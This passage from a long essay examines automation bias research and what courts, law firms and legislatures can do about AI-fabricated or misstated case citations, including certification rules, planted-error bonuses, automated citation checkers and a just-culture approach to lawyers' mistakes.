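Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors, in aviation long before chatbots existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right.

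The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave advice that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed that advice 3.92 times on average.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it anyway, so a lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may still fail to act on that knowledge. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. That benefit helps explain why people keep relying on such tools.

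In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability would help. They told some students to expect to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often. Accountability for other tasks, such as the joystick task, did not bring the same improvement. A law firm that questions its juniors about speed and billable hours should therefore not expect this to make them check citations more carefully.

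The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professionals may also feel so responsible already that an experimenter's demand adds little. If so, the same could be true of lawyers, who sign everything they file.

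Accountability seems to matter more when the machine is less reliable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time. That difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

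### Accountable for the method or the result?

A court can ask a lawyer how she checked her citations or whether they turned out to be real. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how such differences in accountability affect people's thinking. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how they reached their answer. It also helps if they don't know what the audience wants to hear.

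A judge meets most of these conditions, but the timing is often wrong. A lawyer writing a brief has usually chosen her position before she looks for cases, and people who have already committed to a position tend to respond to accountability by defending what they did. The lawyers in *Mata* did this when the judge asked for copies of their cases.

In practice, courts also hold lawyers accountable mainly for results. Rule 11 covers method by requiring a reasonable inquiry, but judges seldom ask about that inquiry until someone finds a fabrication, so a lawyer who checks nothing is unlikely to have to explain if the filing happens to contain none.

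Accountability for method also has limits. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made predictions from several clues. Making them accountable for their method improved their judgement when they could assess each clue separately and add up the results. It did not help when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Confirming a case's name, volume and page resembles the first kind of task. Deciding whether an opinion supports an argument is closer to the second, because the facts of the case may change the meaning of a sentence that sounds helpful.

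### What bonuses and warnings achieve

Researchers can't threaten volunteers with the loss of a licence, so most recent experiments offer bonuses or give warnings. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

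The bonus did not improve accuracy, but it was worth only about 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning, so the result is weak evidence of what a lawyer would do to avoid a suspension. Lack of effort does not seem to have been the main problem, since people who spent longer on the task were no more accurate. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so attitudes mattered more than money. When people had to supply the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, they accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones.

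A larger bonus did little better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, focusing on 280 that an AI fact-checker had been unsure about. Anyone who got at least 80% right could double their hourly pay. Average accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus did seem to help with the sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, which were also harder for people. Accuracy on those rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

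Participants who could see the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict often followed it when it was wrong, even with the bonus. Others saw only the search results and relevant quotations. They reached 73.3% without a bonus, so giving people better evidence helped more than paying them to try harder.

Shaw and Nave found a much larger effect in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 450 people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, along with an optional AI assistant rigged to give bad advice on some of the puzzles. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. People in this group who consulted the assistant rejected its bad advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

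The faulty assistant still lowered the paid group's accuracy. They got 45.5% of the puzzles right with it, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, and lawyers rarely get feedback like this. A lawyer who files a fake case that nobody notices learns only that skipping the check saved her time.

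In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy on puzzles where the assistant's advice was faulty. People who regularly used the assistant got 20.4% of these puzzles right without the limit and 12.1% with it.

Warnings help people catch AI errors, but not enough. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which 616 people classified images of fictitious tissue samples, most of them with help from a biased AI. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, though both mean the same thing. But even people who were warned made more errors with the AI than people who worked without it. Seeing the AI's answer first made them worse at a task they were capable of doing.

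Professionals reviewing text in their own field also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the omissions. The study did not test whether a threat would have improved those figures, but the doctors were checking the kind of message they would normally be responsible for.

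### Looking up a case and judging a summary

The type of error helps explain why incentives only sometimes work. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of simple mistakes such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, which they could find by comparing two cells. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as an emission.

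Finding a non-existent case, like finding the swapped digits, takes a comparison but very little skill. A misstated holding is more like the conceptual error, because finding it takes understanding.

In one experiment, AI reviewers doing a mechanical task caught more errors simply by checking more lines. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafts containing wrong figures and counted how many lines it looked up. The model caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. It also checked more when told that errors were more common. These results may not carry over to people, who get tired and bored.

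The next table shows how much a penalty could achieve for each kind of error, assuming that a lookup exposes 99% of non-existent cases and that the 31% figure applies to misstated holdings. Lawyers reading case law would probably do better than volunteers reading emissions tables.

| Share of lawyers who check | Non-existent cases caught | Misstated holdings caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16% |
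| 90% | 89% | 28% |
| 100% | 99% | 31% |

Even if fear of the penalty made every lawyer check, more than two-thirds of the misstated holdings would still get through, and only a better check would catch more of them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that 308 people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it provided sources. When it provided explanations, they relied more on its answers, right or wrong. For legal work, this suggests putting the relevant page of the court opinion beside each claim in the brief, rather than the AI's explanation of why the claim is correct. This method would fail if the AI also chose a misleading page.

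Prompting people to question the AI can also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance more than the alternatives, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought a different prompt was more helpful, so a firm that chose its checking tools based on staff preference might choose the wrong one.

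However, people can become more suspicious without becoming more accurate. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a test of three measures against over-reliance. Each reduced it in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling when to trust the model. Some became more confident after making a bad decision. Similarly, a lawyer who fears blame might delete a sound argument because she can't tell whether the AI has described the case correctly.

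*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses improved results when they applied to the decisions where human judgement was likely to add the most. But participants considered the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks.

### When errors become rare

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, in a task meant to resemble screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

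A luggage-screening game produced an even larger difference. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Knowing that a search is important does not stop people from missing rare targets. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did. Some misses are hasty responses that people can correct if they get a second chance, so a rule against filing a brief on the day it is finished might catch a few.

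Reviewers still miss fewer errors in total when errors are rarer. At Wolfe's rates, a reviewer looking at 1,000 images would miss 35 tools when half of the images contained one, and three when 1% did. So a more accurate AI model still helps, even if the person checking its output becomes less alert. The gain can disappear if people also use the model much more.

Checking a brief differs somewhat from searching an image, because a lawyer can look up each citation. If she only skims 20 citations for anything odd, she is searching for a rare target and should expect to miss some. Rarity matters much less if she looks up all 20, because each lookup gives a clear answer however many real cases came before it. But if a model invents 0.1% of its citations, only about one 20-citation brief in 50 contains a fake. A lawyer who files a brief every week would find roughly one a year, and after months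 of finding nothing she may well decide that the lookups are a waste of time and stop doing them.

When a lawyer checks AI output for misstated holdings, nothing on the screen shows her that she has misunderstood a case. As misstated holdings become rarer, she is likely to read less attentively.

Rewards for accuracy, like fixed penalties, weaken as errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this happens under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work. A better rule can make the required payment grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as errors approach zero.

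Their solution is for the employer to secretly insert known mistakes into some of the AI's work and pay a bonus to anyone who catches one. The worker's reward for care then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them.

Suppose that looking up 20 cases costs $85 of a lawyer's time, as in the earlier example, and that 0.1% of the model's citations are fabricated. If someone notices 30% of filed fakes, a court would need a penalty of about $14,300 to make the lookups worthwhile. A firm could instead plant a fake in one in ten drafts and pay a bonus of just over $850 for finding it. If the model became ten times more accurate, the court's penalty would have to rise to about $142,000, but the firm's bonus could stay the same.

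Planted errors may also keep people alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and others tried seven ways to get people to miss fewer rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing them to slow down. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also caused more false alarms. If a reviewer wrongly suspects that a case is fake, the only consequence is another lookup. The planted fakes would have to look like the ones the model actually invents, and before filing, the firm would have to remove every one that the reviewer missed.

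### Rules that rely on a human reviewer

Many rules on AI rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

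The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The justice category includes AI intended to help judges research and interpret the law, but it does not normally cover a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief.

Knowing about automation bias protects people only weakly. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid was unreliable and still missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce. In Vicente and Matute's study, participants who were warned did worse than people without AI. Vicente and Matute also criticise current laws for not defining adequate supervision or the skills it requires.

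Ben Green, who studies the public use of algorithms, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. He thinks the policies are harmful as well as ineffective, because a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. When the system fails, the overseer can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

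Defenders of human oversight can reply that an imperfect reviewer is much better than none. *For the record*, a review of tools that write up medical appointments, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Even doctors who catch only a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages spare some patients harm. Defenders can also argue that volunteers working for small bonuses have much less reason to concentrate than professionals whose careers are at risk.

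They can also argue that, because a lawyer can look up a case, it is reasonable to rely on a human reviewer to catch non-existent ones and to punish a reviewer who doesn't look. Much of Green's concern is instead with predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where an official has no way to look up the right answer.

The reply is less convincing for misstated holdings and other errors of judgement, because it compares a reviewed AI with an unreviewed one. Green worries that the promise of review will lead an organisation to use AI where it otherwise would not. Suppose a government office's staff make mistakes in 5% of cases, and an AI system would make them in 12%. If a reviewer catches a third of the AI's mistakes, 8% of cases still contain one, which is more than when staff did the work themselves.

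Green would therefore require agencies to produce evidence that people can do the oversight before relying on it. A law firm could run this kind of test cheaply by giving its lawyers an old brief with ten altered holdings, telling them that AI drafted it, and counting how many of the alterations they find.

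## Would it be better to require proof of checking?

A penalty comes only after a fabrication has reached a court, and a lawyer who fears a penalty may still check badly. Several courts and legislatures have therefore begun to require lawyers to vouch for their citations when they file.

### What signers now have to promise

The UK's Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) requires one of the most demanding promises. Its judges saw many more fictitious authorities in late 2025, despite the publicity around *Ayinde*, and the tribunal changed the form that starts a judicial review. The lawyer must now sign a statement of truth that every authority exists, that the citation given leads to it, and that it supports the proposition. A lawyer who signs and is found to have cited a false authority should ordinarily expect a referral. The old statement covered only facts, and Zubair Rasheed's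 name appeared beside it twice on the form that accompanied his brother's unchecked arguments.

The Supreme Court of Florida adopted a shorter promise in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Everyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The court mainly wanted to replace a patchwork of local orders that made people disclose their use of AI, and it barred Florida's courts from imposing such requirements. A columnist in NY Daily Record (2026) asked whether the new promise shouldn't "go without saying". But because the promise applies whether or not anyone used AI, it gives lawyers no reason to hide their use of it.

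California has gone further by statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574, which limits lawyers' use of AI, on 30 September 2026 (Law360, *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*). The law requires "reasonable steps" to verify anything produced with AI (California Courts Newsroom, *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI*, 2026). It also bans any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", even when nobody used AI (Farella Braun + Martel, *California’s SB 574*). A late amendment changed "the attorney" to "an attorney" (Farella Braun + Martel, *SB 574 Advances*, 2026), so one responsible lawyer on a team can apparently do the reading for the others.

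The rules differ in what they cover and how far they have got:

| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK Upper Tribunal claim form | Each authority exists, is at its citation and supports the point | In use since 2025 |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | In force since 15 June 2026 |
| California SB 574 | An attorney has personally read and verified every citation | Signed; California statutes normally take effect the following 1 January |
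| California ethics rule 3.3, new comment | No authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context | Proposal, open for comment until 12 January 2027 |
| Texas Rule 13 | The signer has verified that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Provisionally approved in June 2026, with a planned start of 1 October |

The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the two rounds of comment that the California ethics proposal has already been through. The current deadline comes from the bar's *Public Comment* page. The Texas wording comes from the Supreme Court of Texas's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), which allowed for changes after a comment period.

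These promises require very different amounts of work. In the earlier example, looking up 20 cases cost $85 of a lawyer's time and reading them cost $1,270. A Florida lawyer could arguably sign after the lookups, at least if she quotes nothing. A lawyer in the Upper Tribunal has to know what each case decided, and one in California has to read the cases or rely on another responsible attorney who has read them. A California firm can have a paralegal confirm that the cases exist, but a lawyer has to verify them again.

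### How a false promise changes the fault

Suppose a lawyer knows that chatbots invent cases and files ten chatbot citations without looking any up. If she signed Florida's statement that the authorities exist, she was reckless, because she vouched for something she didn't know. If she signed a statement like the one in Texas, which says she verified them, she said something she knew was untrue. Knowingly making a false statement makes suspension more likely on the American Bar Association's scale, even though she skipped the same check in both cases.

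A promise like the Texas one would also have given Oklahoma's Supreme Court a sounder basis for finding that Matthew Reeves knowingly made a false statement, whether or not he believed the cases were real.

The wording also matters to a lawyer who checks carefully but misses one fake. She can truthfully certify that she checked, but not that every authority exists. Florida's rule qualifies the signer's promise of "good grounds" with "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but does not qualify the promise that authorities exist. A Florida judge can still spare her, because sanctions are optional. The Upper Tribunal's warning about referral makes no express exception for her either, although the word "ordinarily" leaves room for one.

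### Will people just sign?

Lawyers already sign promises they don't keep. Peter LoDuca did in *Mata*, and so does everyone who breaks Rule 11 by signing an unchecked brief. After a few months, lawyers may read one more sentence above the signature no more carefully than they read a website's terms of use.

The certification sentence probably helps most with people who have not seen it before. The man in *Witkin* said he had not known that AI could invent cases, and a form that made him vouch for each case he cited might have prompted him to check. For an experienced lawyer, it mainly removes an excuse.

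A court could make the promise harder to sign automatically by requiring lawyers to submit some of their checking with it. Judge Wingate's staff now have to print each case they cite and attach it. Courts could similarly require a table that lists each authority with a link, a page number and the sentence that supports the point. At five minutes each, 20 entries would cost about $420 of a lawyer's time. A chatbot could fill in the table, but software could compare each sentence with the cited opinion and reject any that did not appear there. This check would not catch a real sentence taken out of context.

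### How good are automated checkers?

Liu and colleagues measured how well AI models find false citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 short, mostly wrong statements of holdings that language models had written. They tested the models on 390 of these 1,300 passages. For each passage, a model could take up to 30 steps to search the web and the free archive CourtListener, open opinions and keep notes.

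Three measures describe the results. Recall is the share of the errors that the checker finds. Precision is the share of the passages it flags that really are wrong. The F1 score combines the two, as twice their product divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%:

F1 = (2 × 0.844 × 0.408) ÷ (0.844 + 0.408) = 55.0%

Without the search tools, its recall fell to 58.2%. The next table shows recall by kind of error for GPT-5 and two cheaper models. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for a firm to run on its own hardware.

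| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Even the cheaper models found every non-existent case, so a firm doesn't need the best model for that job. The planted fakes were easy to spot, though, because they cited law report series that don't exist. Cases invented by chatbots usually cite a real series, as *Varghese* did, but looking them up exposes them too.

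False alarms would be a bigger problem in real filings than in the test, where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. Suppose a court receives 1,000 citations and only 20 are wrong. If false alarms rise in proportion to the number of sound citations, GPT-5 would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 390 passages. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had the best F1 score (68.8%), would catch about 13 and wrongly flag about 63. Some apparent false alarms are real errors, though. When Liu and colleagues checked GPT-5's apparent mistakes, they found more than ten citation errors that the original human authors had made.

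Newer models have the same trade-off. In the October 2026 test of picking holdings, Demir also tried "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. On its own, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. Accepting its answer only when a cheap decision model agreed cut that to 9.4% and cost about 1% more. But the share of items unnecessarily sent to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might well do better.

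### Does a cheap checker raise the standard of care?

Judge Learned Hand, whose formula compares the burden of taking care with the expected harm, dealt with a similar question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the crews would have received the weather warnings, but few tug companies supplied radios. Hand held the tugs responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

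By the same reasoning, a lawyer who files a non-existent case cannot defend herself by showing that her colleagues don't use a checker. Once software can look up every citation for a few dollars, the lookup is worthwhile at almost any risk of a fake. The argument is weaker for misstated holdings, because someone has to read the cases behind every flag, including the false ones. A clean report is also a poor defence to a charge of misstating a holding, because even GPT-5 missed one in six misstatements.

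A checker also creates evidence. If it flagged a case and the lawyer cited that case in a filing without looking it up, the court has a record that she saw the risk, which supports a finding of recklessness. Lawyers might avoid running a checker so that no such record exists. Courts could remove this incentive by treating failing to run a checker as at least as serious as ignoring a flag without good reason.

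### Should courts check every filing?

Courts could run the lookup themselves when a document arrives and return it if a cited source can't be found. This would keep the opponent and the judge from spending any time on the fake. It would also catch fakes in cases where neither side checks, as in *Withers*.

Routine checks would also allow smaller penalties. Raising detection from 30% to 95% would cut the $14,300 penalty in the earlier lookup example to about $4,500.

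However, lawyers might stop checking and let the court do it for them. A filer who can correct a returned document for free has no reason to look anything up first. Courts could charge for each rejected filing, or allow one free correction and record any after that. They would also need to tell filers that accepting a filing does not mean the cases support its argument.

Automatic rejections must also be accurate, especially when a deadline is close. A court should let the filer answer a flag by attaching a copy of the case. It should also leave quotations and holdings out of the automatic check, because false alarms about them would delay many sound filings.

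### Cases that a free checker can't find

The main obstacle to reliable lookups is access to case law. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of the 27,949 different citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from the briefs they collected, or about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which those companies assign to decisions in their own databases. When genuine citations in the test were missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. GPT-5 did better partly because it kept searching, and in one case it found a court ruling that quoted the missing citation.

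Reading the opinion can be difficult even when the archive has it. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The federal courts' own system charges by the page. CourtListener does not show whether a later court has overruled a case.

Westlaw and Lexis can check much more, and both now warn readers about rulings that discuss fake authorities. UNC Law Library counted 889 such rulings on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw in June 2026. Lexis is also preparing labels that explain what is wrong with each suspect citation. This helps subscribers, but people without lawyers seldom have a subscription. In Canada, an Ontario tribunal could reasonably expect a litigant to confirm a case with "a simple search on CanLII", the free national database.

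American courts could narrow the gap without making publishers give away their products. They could require filers to add the docket number and date to any Westlaw or Lexis citation and to attach decisions that are not freely available. A free lookup that returned only the case name, court and date for a Westlaw or Lexis number would also settle most questions about whether a case exists.

### What aviation and medicine do with mistakes

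Better checks still leave the question of how to treat people who miss something. Airlines and hospitals often use an approach called "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. The engineer and lawyer David Marx developed a widely used version with three responses:

- Human error is a slip that the person did not intend. Managers console the person and look for a change that would prevent the next slip.
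- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices or wrongly thinks is justified. Managers coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut.
- Reckless behaviour is a conscious choice to take a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Managers punish it.

The response depends on the behaviour, not on how much damage it caused. Some organisations add a "substitution test", in which they consider whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

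The approach also relies on people reporting near misses, which are errors that someone catches before they do harm. NASA has collected confidential reports for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1976. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can report it within ten days, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds out about the breach another way, it can still record a violation, but it does not fine a pilot who reported in time or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

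Lawyers have nothing quite like this for fake citations. Tahir Mohammed, the immigration adviser who suspected Google's "AI Mode", reported himself to two regulators before his tribunal hearing. The Upper Tribunal said it would have referred him if he had not already reported himself. His report may have shown good faith, but it gave him no protection from the regulators he would have faced anyway.

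A scheme for lawyers could collect the fakes that firms catch before filing, which never appear in a database of rulings. Lawyers could report which tool produced the fake, on what subject, and which check found it. An insurer or a law school would be a better host than a regulator, since few lawyers would volunteer a mistake to the body that can suspend them. The scheme would have to remove clients' details. If the fake had already reached a court, the lawyer would still have to correct it there, even if reporting it protected her from discipline.

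### Three fake citations

The table applies just culture to three lawyers who each file one invented case.

| What happened | Just culture | What courts tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| She looked up all 20 citations, but a last round of AI editing replaced one with a fake | Console her, and run the check on the final version | Many would be lenient, but Oregon's tariff is $500 and the Upper Tribunal's warning points to a referral |
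| He stopped looking up cases after months of correct answers, under a heavy workload | Coach him, and give him time to check | Fine or reprimand him, and often spare the firm |
| He filed unchecked citations a month after a judge had warned him about the same thing | Punish him | Punish him, sometimes with suspension or worse |

The biggest difference is in the second row. Courts usually punish the lawyer's shortcut and say little about the workload that encouraged it. An investigator applying just culture would look at the firm first. The investigator would also treat a colleague who took the same shortcut the same way, even if all the cases he cited were real, while a court would never hear of him.

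There are good reasons not to copy the approach entirely. A pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash, while a lawyer who skips a check saves time and leaves most of the risk to others. The substitution test also conflicts with *The T.J. Hooper*. If most lawyers in a busy firm file without looking up their cases, the test would excuse them all, even though each lookup takes seconds.

The test is more useful for errors that a careful person could miss. If most competent lawyers would have misread the same opinion, a fine would do little to improve anyone's reading. It is sensible to console or coach lawyers who misread a case, and to expect everyone to look up whether a case exists.

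### Why these schemes still need penalties

A certificate with no penalty behind it changes little for someone willing to sign without checking, and the rules in force reflect this. The Upper Tribunal attached a warning about referral to its statement of truth, and Florida's rule lists possible sanctions from reprimand to contempt and dismissal.

Protected reporting depends on penalties too. A pilot gains from reporting to NASA because the FAA could otherwise suspend her licence. If lawyers faced no discipline for fakes, protection would give them no reason to report. The protection also needs a limit, such as the FAA's for repeat violations, or a lawyer could keep filing unchecked work and reporting each fake as it came to light.

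The Texas draft requires judges to presume good faith, hear from the signer before imposing a sanction, give written reasons and make any sanction proportionate to the violation. Before holding someone in contempt, striking out a filing or dismissing a case, a judge must try a milder measure or explain why that would not be enough. An official comment says the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret real cases, so a lawyer who read an opinion and misunderstood it should face little risk of a sanction.
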